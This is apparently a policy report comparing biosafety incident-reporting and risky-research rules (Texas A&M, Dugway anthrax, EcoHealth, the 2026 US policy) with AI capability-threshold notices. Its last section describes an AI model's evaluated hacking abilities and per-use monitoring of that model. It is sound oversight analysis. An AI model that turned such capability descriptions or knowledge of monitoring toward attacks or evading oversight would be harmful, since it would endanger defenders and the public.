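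*High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes what followed. Programme inspectors made a routine visit 13 days after the exposure but did not notice it, since even the researcher did not know she was infected. She fell ill more than six weeks after the experiment, and her doctor thought she had flu. Tests confirmed brucellosis in April. She told the university, but it did not tell the programme.

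A year later the Sunshine Project, a non-profit group that monitored biodefence research, found the case in documents it had obtained under Texas's freedom of information law. The university reported the case only after that.

Inspectors who followed up also found that the university had not reported several workers with raised levels of antibodies to *Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever. The university doubted that the exposures had happened in its laboratories, and argued that an antibody result should count as an exposure only if symptoms followed. But about half of the people who catch Q fever never show symptoms. Officials rejected the university's interpretation and published guidance on such cases in January 2008. Unlike the *Brucella* case, which was a failure to send a report, this dispute was about what counted as an exposure.

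The CDC suspended Texas A&M's select agent work in July 2007. The following February, the university agreed to pay $1 million, then the largest fine for select agent violations, according to CIDRAP's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008). The rules allowed fines of up to $500,000 per violation, and the inspector general's office counted more than a dozen violations, so the maximum would have been over $6 million.

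The university's president, Elsa Murano, said she had proposed the large fine so that the work could restart sooner, which suggests the suspension hurt the university more than the fine did. Edward Hammond, who ran the Sunshine Project, was unsure how much a million-dollar fine would deter other institutions and thought the publicity had been the worst penalty.

Other fines were much smaller. HHS OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins* lists five settlements between 2009 and 2011, ranging from $25,000 to $110,000. In one, a Wisconsin university paid $40,000 for carrying out restricted experiments without approval, even though it had disclosed them itself and cooperated fully. That settlement might have made laboratory lawyers hesitate to recommend disclosure.

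### Live anthrax from Dugway

The Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah irradiated anthrax spores to kill them, then shipped them to other laboratories as dead material. Some spores survived, and Dugway's tests failed to detect them. On May 22, 2015, a private company told the CDC that it had found live spores in a shipment, according to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015).

The Defense Department had been shipping inadequately inactivated anthrax for more than a decade. CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors* reported a Pentagon review panel's count of 86 outside laboratories that had received it. GAO later reported a total of 575 shipments to 194 laboratories and contractors between 2004 and 2015. Of those recipients, 106 were what GAO calls secondary recipients.

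Dugway had not detected the failure, so it could not report it. The company's message, however, worked well as a notice. Investigators traced the material to its source, and the Pentagon halted production, handling, testing and shipment. U.S. Forces Korea reported that Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work commended the laboratory that had raised the alarm. *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax* (Burns, 2016) reported that a general and 11 other people faced possible punishment.

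The programme had also made this kind of failure hard to count. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) found that the programme did not ask laboratories, on its reporting form, to identify cases in which they had failed to kill an agent completely. The programme knew of ten such incidents between 2003 and 2015, and the auditors found 11 more. It had missed more than half of the known incidents even though it had inspectors, a standard form and a legal duty to collect reports.

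### An unregistered laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly vacant warehouse. Inside she found an unlicensed laboratory with nearly 1,000 mice and containers labelled with the names of pathogens. The CDC said it found no select agents there. A House committee complained in 2023 that the agency had refused to test the samples, and said that one freezer was labelled "Ebola". In early 2026 the FBI and local police searched a house in Las Vegas linked to the same operator and found vials of unidentified liquid in refrigerators.

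A city employee enforcing building rules found the Reedley laboratory by chance. Nobody has established that its operator broke the select agent rules. But if a select agent had been there, the programme would have had no inspection schedule for the site, no list of staff and no official responsible for sending reports.

Select agents have turned up at unregistered sites at least 100 times since 2003, according to a Federal Register notice described in *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting for Discovered Select Agents and Toxins*. Some holders may not have known they had an agent, for instance because it was in an old freezer. A duty to report does little about a laboratory whose owner doesn't know the rule applies or intends to ignore it.

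### How much credit do the reports deserve?

In some cases, reports led investigators to trace missing shipments they would not otherwise have known to look for. In 2008 two laboratories reported packages missing in transit. The FBI recovered one within three days, and agriculture department investigators found the other within five hours. In an earlier case, the FBI traced a missing shipment to Belgium, where someone had already incinerated it.

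The medical benefits are less certain. The Texas researcher became seriously ill partly because her doctor didn't know what she had been working with, so prompt attention to an exposure can matter a great deal. But a laboratory can arrange treatment without notifying the federal government, and the annual figures don't show how many of the 945 people in 2024 would have gone without care without a duty to report.

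Anderson-Samways and Acharya conclude that the programme has made the country safer, but most of their evidence concerns powers other than compulsory reporting. From 2003 through 2016, the programme suspended or revoked the registrations of ten organisations; about 300 were registered in 2016. Between January 2014 and December 2021, laboratories asked whether 113 experiments needed special approval. Twenty did, and officials refused eight of those because they could have made a human disease harder to control.

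The refusals were possible because laboratories had to ask permission rather than just notify the government. A report can lead to a suspension, but Texas A&M's suspension followed a discovery by a campaign group, and it worked because the university needed a registration to continue. California's AI law requires developers to report, but they don't need a licence to operate, so the state has no registration to suspend.

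The study has weaknesses as a test of the whole programme. It relies partly on interviews with three former CDC officials, all of whom had worked with the programme, and it has no comparison group of similar laboratories outside the system. National rules on holding these agents began with the programme, so there are no earlier reports to compare either. Anderson-Samways and Acharya also acknowledge possible drawbacks. One interviewee knew a scientist who expected to wait a year for registration, and in surveys from 2004 and 2005 more than a fifth of select agent researchers said the rules were affecting their ability to collaborate.

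Experience with diagnostic laboratories suggests that a duty to report can produce many reports without a licensing system, at least when the sender has little reason to feel guilty. A hospital laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's sample doesn't need to register if it meets the conditions for an exemption, but it must report any release. These unregistered laboratories sent 190 of the 273 release reports in 2024.

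By 2020, more than a decade of reporting still had not eliminated one well-understood kind of accident. Typically, staff handle a sample on an open bench because they don't yet know what is in it. In 2009, unregistered laboratories reported 102 cases of select agents being handled without protective equipment such as a safety cabinet. They reported 153 in 2010, 117 in 2011 and 84 in 2020. Some of these cases may be unavoidable, and the numbers depend on how many infected patients turn up.

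Reports also do less good if they don't reach people who can change policy. A GAO review of eight federal departments with high-containment laboratories found that senior officials at four of them did not routinely receive incident reports. No rule required anyone to send them. The Scientist's *Security Lapses in Handling of Deadly Pathogens* describes a later audit, which found that the select agent programme itself lacked independent oversight. The CDC, for example, helps run the programme and also has its own high-containment laboratories.

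### Safety or silence?

From 2013 through 2015, 201 of the 275 organisations that the CDC oversaw reported no theft, loss or release. The CDC worried that some of the 201 were hiding events and might pose more risk than organisations that reported regularly, so it asked the inspector general to look into this.

A rough calculation suggests that luck does not explain the silence. Registered laboratories sent 119 reports in 2012. At that rate, 275 organisations would average about 1.3 reports each over three years. Suppose that all of them faced the same risk and reported everything. The chance that any one of them had nothing to report would then be

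e^(−1.3) ≈ 0.27,

and about 75 organisations would have stayed silent, far fewer than 201. So either a minority of laboratories have most of the accidents, or many laboratories don't report theirs.

The HHS inspector general's survey gives some support to the innocent explanation. Of the 21 organisations that took part, seven had never reported anything. Those seven averaged three laboratories each, against nine for the others, and had half as many lead scientists. One of them only stored agents. The inspector general found no evidence that any of the 21 was under-reporting.

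That is fairly weak reassurance, because the investigators chose a small sample that did not represent the whole programme and did not verify the answers. They checked whether inspectors had cited the organisations that reported nothing for failing to report, but inspectors who were at Texas A&M days after an infection had missed it. Eight of the 21 also said that fear of the consequences could discourage reporting. Joseph Kanabrocki, a biosafety expert quoted in CIDRAP's *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk*, favoured treating workers' exposures separately from thefts and losses, which he thought would encourage people to report them.

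Auditors could get better evidence by comparing laboratories' reports with records that aren't written for the regulator, such as clinic visits, routine blood tests, repair logs and internal accident books. Blood tests exposed the Q fever cases at Texas A&M, and a customer's test exposed Dugway's shipments of live anthrax. If auditors checked a random sample of laboratories and found few missing reports, the low counts would be much more convincing. They could also compare each laboratory's reports with the amount of risky work it does. A large, busy laboratory that hasn't reported a needle-stick in five years deserves a visit before a small one that mostly stores samples.

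Reports more than tripled between 2007 and 2009, after the Texas scandal and the new guidance, while the number of confirmed releases stayed at one. Some of the increase probably came from diagnostic laboratories learning the rules, but it still suggests that the early counts were low partly because many incidents went unreported.

Thefts are the hardest incidents for compulsory reporting to capture, because a laboratory may not notice one. The table shows no confirmed thefts in any year. But GAO described a flask of anthrax spores at an Army laboratory that investigators linked to the letter attacks of 2001. The flask originally held a litre of liquid with 30 billion spores per millilitre. Someone could have taken some and topped up the flask with water, and normal error in counting spores could have hidden a loss of up to 5%, or about 1.5 trillion spores.

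## What happened when risky experiments, rather than accidents, had to be reported?

The US rules on risky experiments, including the policies on dual-use research of concern (DURC), are biology's closest match to AI threshold notices. Very few projects reached the highest level of review under these rules. In the best-documented case, officials received the worrying result in an annual report and did nothing about it for years. In July 2026 the government replaced all of these rules with a ban on funding the riskiest work, but by late November its main funder of medical research had not explained how it would apply the ban.

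### Fifteen agents and seven kinds of experiment

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped fund the work. The US government asked its biosecurity advisers about the results only after the teams had sent their papers to journals.

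The first DURC policy followed in March 2012. It covered research on 15 listed agents, including Ebola, anthrax and the reconstructed 1918 flu virus, that might have one of seven effects:

1. making the agent more harmful
2. weakening immunity or a vaccine's protection against it
3. helping it resist treatment or escape detection
4. making it more stable or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
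6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an extinct agent.

A project that met both tests still counted as DURC only if someone could reasonably anticipate that others might directly misuse its results to cause serious harm.

At first, federal agencies screened the work they funded. A second policy in 2014 moved much of this screening to universities and laboratories because they "are most familiar with the life sciences research conducted in their facilities" (Federal Register, 2014). The lead scientist flagged a project and a committee at the institution reviewed it. The institution then had 30 days to notify the funding agency and, if the work was DURC, 90 days to draft a plan for reducing the risk. The agency had to approve the plan, so officials received a proposed response soon after the warning.

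Scientists generally know whether they are working with Ebola, so the list made the first test easy to apply. But it didn't include any coronaviruses, even the one that causes SARS. It also left out mousepox. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for pest mice reported that, by adding a single gene to mousepox, they had accidentally produced a virus that killed even some vaccinated animals. Mousepox is harmless to people, but the same change might work in smallpox, a related virus.

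### A review that saw three projects

In October 2014 the government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. (MERS, like SARS, is a severe disease caused by a coronavirus.) It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a new review system called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO).

Under P3CO, funding agencies had to refer any proposal "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. The policy had no list of agents. It covered any pathogen that someone had made more transmissible or more virulent, and that was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. A panel from across the department then weighed the risks and benefits before the agency decided whether to fund the work.

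By early 2023 the panel had reviewed only three projects, two of which continued Fouchier's and Kawaoka's research on bird flu. Perhaps few scientists wanted to do such experiments, or perhaps funding agencies failed to recognise them. A national survey of biosafety professionals in spring 2024 gives some reason to suspect the second. Of the 361 who answered the question, 63 said their workplace did research that might generate enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, and another 44 didn't know. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institution, and P3CO covered only research that the health department funded. Even so, it would be surprising if those workplaces together accounted for only three projects.

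GAO's *HHS Could Improve Oversight of Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2023) found the P3CO policy unclear and warned of gaps that could let research proceed without proper oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* describes one of GAO's recommendations, which was for HHS to set a written standard for "reasonably anticipated". Without one, an official at one institute might refer a project with a 5% chance of producing a dangerous virus, while an official at another might refer only projects with at least a 50% chance.

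The government's own biosecurity advisers also criticised the definition. The Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus* quotes their warning that requiring both high transmissibility and high virulence "could result in overlooking some research". They had good reason to worry, because a virus that kills only a small share of the people it infects can still kill millions if it spreads widely enough.

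### EcoHealth Alliance and the tenfold rule

EcoHealth Alliance was a New York non-profit that studied how animal viruses reach people. In 2014 NIH's infectious disease institute, NIAID, gave it a five-year grant for research on bat coronaviruses, and EcoHealth passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Scientists there replaced the spike gene of a bat virus called WIV1 with spike genes from other bat viruses. The spike is the protein that lets a coronavirus enter cells.

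In 2016 NIAID asked whether the funding pause covered this work. EcoHealth argued that it didn't, and offered a safeguard in case the hybrids turned out to be more dangerous than expected. NIAID accepted the argument and made a version of the safeguard a condition of the grant. If a hybrid showed evidence of growing more than one log better than its parent, EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with it and immediately give the data to NIAID and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee. One log is a factor of ten, so the condition was

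log₁₀(growth of hybrid ÷ growth of parent) > 1.

This was a real threshold notice, with a numerical trigger, named recipients and a duty to stop.

EcoHealth's fourth annual report, submitted in April 2018, described an experiment on mice that carried the human version of the protein that the viruses use to enter cells. In the first days after infection, the lungs of mice given the hybrids contained far more viral genetic material than those of mice given WIV1. Critics who later read the report's chart estimated that the difference peaked at about 10,000-fold. It had mostly disappeared by the end of the experiment. NIAID did not invoke the tenfold rule, and it funded the fifth year.

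The fifth report was due in September 2019, but EcoHealth did not submit it until August 2021. It showed that mice infected with one of the hybrids had become sicker than mice infected with WIV1. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had broken the terms of its grant by failing to report this finding right away. NIH called the result unexpected, and said the viruses in the experiment could not have become the virus that causes COVID-19 because they were too distantly related to it.

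EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in April 2018, as soon as it knew of them, and that NIH had raised no objection. It also disputed that the hybrids had crossed the threshold. The test counted copies of the viruses' genetic material, which can come from fragments and dead virus, so it did not directly measure growth. EcoHealth added that the difference had disappeared by the later days of the experiment.

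The rule did not specify when to measure growth, and the choice of day can change the result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the parent virus reaches 1,000 copies per gram of lung on day two and 1,000,000 on day six, while the hybrid reaches 1,000,000 on both days. The hybrid is three logs ahead on day two and level on day six. It has clearly grown faster, but it has grown "more than one log better" only if measured on day two.

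EcoHealth was therefore right that the data fell short of proof. But the grant required it to act on *evidence* of enhanced growth, and a large early difference was surely evidence. It would have been sensible to stop, send NIAID the chart with a note about its limits, and argue about the measurement afterwards. EcoHealth instead included the result in a long routine report, where an official could easily miss its importance.

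NIH, which was supposed to receive the reports, also failed. The health department's inspector general reported in January 2023 that neither NIH nor EcoHealth had monitored the work effectively. NIH did not follow up on the missing fifth report until it was nearly two years late. NIH had also decided that the research did not involve enhanced pandemic pathogens, so the P3CO panel did not review it. When NIH later asked for the original laboratory records, EcoHealth could not get them from Wuhan.

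The health department suspended EcoHealth's federal funding in May 2024. In January 2025 it barred the organisation and its former president, Peter Daszak, from receiving federal funds for five years, citing the late report among other failures. EcoHealth said that NIH's online system had locked it out when it tried to submit the report, but NIH found no sign of this in the system's records. The penalty was severe because EcoHealth depended heavily on federal grants, but it came almost seven years after the first warning signs in the data.

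### More dangerous than what?

EcoHealth's grant at least specified which virus to use for comparison. In 2022, scientists at Boston University put the spike of the Omicron variant onto an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. The hybrid killed 80% of infected mice, the early strain killed 100%, and Omicron killed none. Whether the hybrid counted as less dangerous or much more dangerous therefore depended on which of the two original viruses it was compared with.

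Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) reports that NIH rebuked the university for not asking permission, and notes that the hybrid was less lethal than the original strain. The university answered that it had paid for the experiments itself, that its own biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved them, and that it had no duty to tell NIH. The dispute was about funding as well as biology, because whether the federal rules covered an experiment could depend on who paid for it.

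### Lists and judgement

These cases show why regulators have struggled to choose between a list and a general test. Two people who consult a list will usually reach the same answer, and an inspector can check it later. But a list doesn't cover a new or neglected pathogen until someone adds it, and a scientist can avoid the rules by working on a close relative of a listed agent. A general test, such as "reasonably anticipated", covers those pathogens too, but the first person to apply it is often the scientist with the most to lose from a delay.

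Neither method handles surprises well if scientists apply it only once, at the proposal stage. The Australian team didn't expect to make a deadlier mousepox, so even an honest forecast might have missed it. The tenfold rule handled surprises better because it applied to results as they came in.

The DURC policies also needed judgement, because someone had to decide whether work on a listed agent might have one of the seven effects. Some institutions evidently found this hard. In the 2024 survey, 50 of the 407 people who answered did not know whether their workplace did research that the DURC policy covered. Most of them had jobs that included biosafety, so ordinary laboratory staff would probably have been even less sure.

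Many institutions also had few people to make such decisions. Of the 392 respondents who gave a figure, 168 worked at institutions with two or fewer biosafety or biosecurity staff. Institutions with larger teams reported more effective ways to raise concerns, such as anonymous hotlines. Public institutions reviewed more experiments that fell outside the DURC policy than for-profit companies did, so scrutiny depended partly on where a scientist worked. Only about half of those invited to take the survey responded, and the survey relied on their own accounts, so it cannot show how many projects institutions misclassified.

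GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that the health department did not consistently disclose how it weighed risks and benefits, or how many projects involved potentially dangerous pathogens. Outsiders therefore can't tell from public records whether three P3CO reviews were roughly the right number or far too few.

### A compromise that lasted until the day before it began

In May 2024 the White House published a policy that combined the two methods. One category covered a much longer list of agents, and the other covered pathogens that might cause a pandemic, whether or not they were on a list. The policy also defined "reasonably anticipated", as GAO had asked. An outcome met the definition if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". They did not need to be confident that it would happen, but highly unlikely outcomes did not count.

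The new policy would have required many more reviews. COGR, an association of research universities, said it "vastly expands" the agents and experiments that needed review and would place substantial new burdens on institutions. The policy was still narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

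Universities spent a year preparing for the policy, which was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or give it dangerous new abilities.

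The deadline for a new policy fell in early September 2025, and Reason (2025) reported later that month that it had passed without one. The White House did not approve a policy until July 20, 2026, more than 14 months after the order. In the meantime, NIH had to decide which projects were dangerous under a definition that many scientists found unclear. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted that several experts had called the order's wording vague and overly broad within a day of its signing.

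#### Forty paused projects

In its *Implementation Update* of May 7, 2025, NIH first asked the people it funded to identify their own dangerous work and plan how to stop it safely. In June it announced that it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign organisations in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for all other dangerous gain-of-function research. The University of Maine told its researchers about this and that they had to review their ongoing work.

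NIH officials then disagreed about what to pause. NIH's leaders had asked NIAID for every project that could meet the definition. NIAID's staff drew up a list, then removed the projects they judged not to be dangerous. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, overruled them and ordered the full list paused, according to an NIH statement reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. NIH called the staff's assessment inappropriate because the final decision was to be made in a later process.

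The staff knew the science and wanted to spare harmless projects, while the leadership wanted to pause anything doubtful until someone more independent could review it. The review took much longer than anyone had planned. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, counts 40 projects paused in 2025 that would stay paused under the new policy. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually treatable. NIH also stopped some antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen.

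If most of those 40 projects are harmless, the combination of a broad trigger and an automatic stop has delayed useful medical research for over a year. A duty only to notify would have caused much less delay, but it would also have let any dangerous experiments continue.

### The rule in December 2026

The policy now in force is the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which the United States Government (2026) adopted on July 20. It formally replaces the DURC policies, P3CO and the 2024 policy, but leaves the select agent rules in place.

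The new policy keeps the seven effects from 2012 almost word for word but drops the list of agents, so any microbe, infectious material or biological toxin that can cause harm may count. Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks or achieves one of the effects, or has a "substantial risk" of doing so, if the result could have significant negative consequences for society. Research that could potentially do so needs a review by a new independent body, which should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. Computer work that only designs a dangerous agent is generally exempt, but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make one.

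The lead scientist must first state in writing whether a proposed project meets either definition. The scientist's institution certifies that statement, and the funding agency checks it. The review body may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year, but even at the maximum rate it would miss three in four false negatives.

Scientists must also watch for surprises once the work is under way:

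- If a project that has not had an independent review begins to look potentially dangerous, the scientist should halt it, analyse the risks with the institution's review committee and inform the funding agency.
- If a project that has had a review becomes riskier, the scientist should halt it and notify both the institution and the agency, which decide whether it needs new safeguards or another review.
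- If any project may meet the definition of banned research, the scientist must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours.

The last rule resembles the condition in EcoHealth's grant, except that it has a firm deadline and no numerical threshold. The deadline would make it harder to claim that a routine annual report satisfied the rule. But scientists could disagree even more about whether the rule applied, because they would have to judge both the biology and the possible consequences for society.

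The penalties are now heavier. A scientist or institution that fails to "recognize and report" unexpected banned research can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science grants for up to five years. These penalties could apply to an honest mistake as well as a cover-up. A knowingly false statement could also expose an institution to a claim under the federal law against defrauding the government.

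| Rule | Trigger | Who decides first | What follows | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DURC policies (2012 and 2014) | One of 15 agents, one of seven effects and foreseeable misuse | Funding agency, and from 2014 the scientist and institution | Notice and a plan to reduce risk | Replaced |
| P3CO (2017) | Enhanced pathogen, likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent | Funding agency | Department review before funding | Replaced |
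| 2024 policy | Longer list of agents, plus possible pandemic pathogens | Scientist and institution | Review and a plan to reduce risk | Replaced |
| 2026 policy | Any harmful agent, one of seven effects and significant consequences for society | Scientist and institution | Ban on funding, or independent review | In force, with guidance still to come from NIH |

The government has not finished implementing the policy. Funding agencies had until October 18 to set up the independent review body and until November 17 to publish their guidance, although another passage of the policy gives them until mid-January 2027 to publish it. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said in July that the projects NIH had flagged would stay paused until the agency set its own requirements. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes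 for its researchers, still described the projects as paused and listed no such requirements.

### Is the new definition any clearer?

ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from the health department's emergency preparedness office, presents the policy as one clear standard that replaces several subjective ones. A single policy helps because a scientist no longer has to work out which of several overlapping reviews applies. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the main change as a shift from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research.

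The test is still subjective. The government defines "has the potential" with the same words it used for "reasonably anticipated" in 2024, so a project goes to review if there is a "non-trivial likelihood" of a dangerous result. A "substantial risk" bars it from funding. The government sets no number for either phrase. If experts put the chance at 10%, one panel could call that non-trivial and allow the work with changes, while another could call it substantial and reject it.

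Under the policy, scientists are also supposed to weigh a project's possible contribution to new medicines against its possible harm to society. Two scientists who agree about what an experiment would produce could therefore classify it differently if only one of them expects it to lead to a vaccine.

Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls on such research, thinks officials could apply the policy in ways that are anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told reporters that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research, according to 虎嗅网.

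The American Society for Microbiology, whose members would bear much of the burden, objected mainly to the breadth of the definitions. ASM (2026) argued that shutting down some of the research these definitions cover would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. The objection has some force because ordinary work often involves the seven effects. A scientist who wants to know whether a bacterium could become resistant to a new antibiotic may grow it with the drug and see what survives, which can produce a resistant strain. Whether that counts as dangerous depends almost entirely on how officials interpret "significant negative societal consequences".

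Worked examples would probably help more than another definition. Officials could publish short descriptions of experiments they had banned, reviewed or cleared, giving their reasons but leaving out sensitive details. The new review body must report on its recommendations every year, so it could start this collection. Officials could also supplement the general test with a short list of clear cases, such as any attempt to make smallpox spread more easily, to leave less room for wishful thinking about the worst experiments.

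### Research without federal money

These policies do little about privately funded research, which the terms of federal grants mostly don't cover. U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns against gain-of-function research, reports in *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* that the government's biosecurity advisers found private work with pandemic risks going on largely out of sight.

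The 2026 policy covers some of this work through the institutions that host it. A university that receives federal life-science funding must look for banned or potentially dangerous research paid for by others and report it to its main federal funder once a year. That would probably have covered an experiment like Boston University's, if it met the definition. But the deadline is much looser than for federally funded work. If a privately funded project produced a more transmissible virus just after the university filed its report, the government might not hear about it for almost a year, whereas a federally funded scientist would have to report the same result within 24 hours.

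A company that receives no federal funding has no duty under the policy. The government "strongly" encourages it to follow similar procedures and warns that not doing so may affect its chances of future grants and contracts, but that matters little to a firm that never intends to apply. The policy acknowledges that stopping all such research would take a new law, and Congress has not passed one. Until it does, a privately funded laboratory could make an unlisted virus far more dangerous without having to tell any federal official, unless some other law applied.

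## How reliably can anyone tell that an AI system has crossed a threshold?

Developers can sometimes prove that a model has a dangerous ability but can rarely prove that it lacks one. Many threshold decisions therefore end with a company saying it "cannot rule out" the danger. OpenAI had unusually direct evidence for its finding about Astra, yet outside experts had already argued that earlier models met the threshold. Dangerous models are also probably rare among the versions that companies test, so even a good test could produce mostly false alarms.

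### From a threat scenario to a decision

A developer starts with a scenario in which someone uses a model to cause a catastrophe, then asks which steps the model might make easier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports Astra's abilities and safety tests, describes this process for biological weapons. OpenAI assumes that a novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, such as working out why an experiment failed. It can't ask novices to make a weapon, so it tests the model on harmless proxy tasks.

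Four of these proxies are sets of questions about laboratory problems. OpenAI compares the model's scores with cut-offs based on how human experts perform.

| Test | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Obscure practical knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

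OpenAI trains its models to refuse risky questions, so a low score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. As a safety margin, the company counts every refusal as a correct answer. Astra passed three of the four cut-offs with this margin and only two without it. The cut-offs are also rough. OpenAI set the one for unpublished procedures using 12 scientists, so few that replacing one or two could have moved it noticeably.

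Developers can also run "uplift" studies, in which some participants do laboratory work with a model's help and others do it without. These studies measure the danger more directly than a quiz but take much longer. Outside specialists may also test the model, as the non-profit SecureBio did for Astra's biological abilities.

Managers then decide what the results mean. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat scenarios and recommends safeguards. The company's leaders decide whether a model is safe enough to release, though the company also wants to sell it.

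The decision gets harder at higher thresholds. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology covers a model that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new pathogen, or could make a biological threat entirely without human help. OpenAI checks for this with four proxy tests, including one on predicting how small changes to a protein affect its function. Astra scored 0.40 on that test, below the cut-off of 0.60, and fell short on the other three, so OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical. But OpenAI admits that these cut-offs are hard to set. It based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous at 0.60 rather than at, say, 0.35.

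### Why developers say they "cannot rule out" a danger

A developer knows that its model can break into a well-defended computer once the model has done so. If the model fails, someone might still get it to succeed with better instructions, extra tools, more time or further training. OpenAI therefore describes its test results as a lower bound on what Astra can do.

This was why Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections in May 2025 without having determined that the model was dangerous. OpenAI took a similar position on Astra's biological abilities in 2026, treating the model as "High", the level below Critical, while acknowledging that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion. It also suspected that two of the three tests Astra had passed were now so easy that they could not distinguish between strong models.

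"Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard for choosing safeguards, because unnecessary protections usually do less harm than a catastrophe. It is less useful to an official who receives a notice, because it could describe a 5% or an 80% chance that the model is dangerous. A notice would be much more informative if it included the company's estimate of that chance and the result most likely to change it.

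### What OpenAI found in Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems or, given only a broad goal, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target.

On August 7, 2026, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out this level of ability. It based its firmer conclusion of September 1 partly on trials against real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the software's source code and standard research tools, then supervised without offering ideas.

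Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser's protections and run its own code on the computer. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access to an operating system into full control.

Outside testers got more mixed results. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Differences in targets, tools or time might explain why these results differ from OpenAI's.

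OpenAI's conclusion looks right, because a model that can break into a current browser and take over an operating system unaided is the kind of model the threshold was meant to catch. But the wording allowed a different conclusion, because the threshold requires "many" systems and the system card describes successful expert-led attacks on one browser and one operating system. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have cited Irregular's results and said that the model fell short.

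#### What followed

OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August and also began to monitor every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored. The threshold was not the only reason for the slowdown, since OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra.

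OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on September 3, two days after the company confirmed that the model was Critical. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the new safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work. The August warning gave defenders 27 days to prepare, compared with the two they would have had if they had waited for the confirmed finding.

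Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". The official did not mention the test results, so it is unclear how much the administration learned about what Astra could do. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested Astra, but the results in the system card concern how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning, not its hacking ability.

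A possible finding can easily be reported as a confirmed one. On August 25, a week before OpenAI confirmed anything, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company had said Astra "hit a critical safety threshold".

### Had earlier models already qualified?

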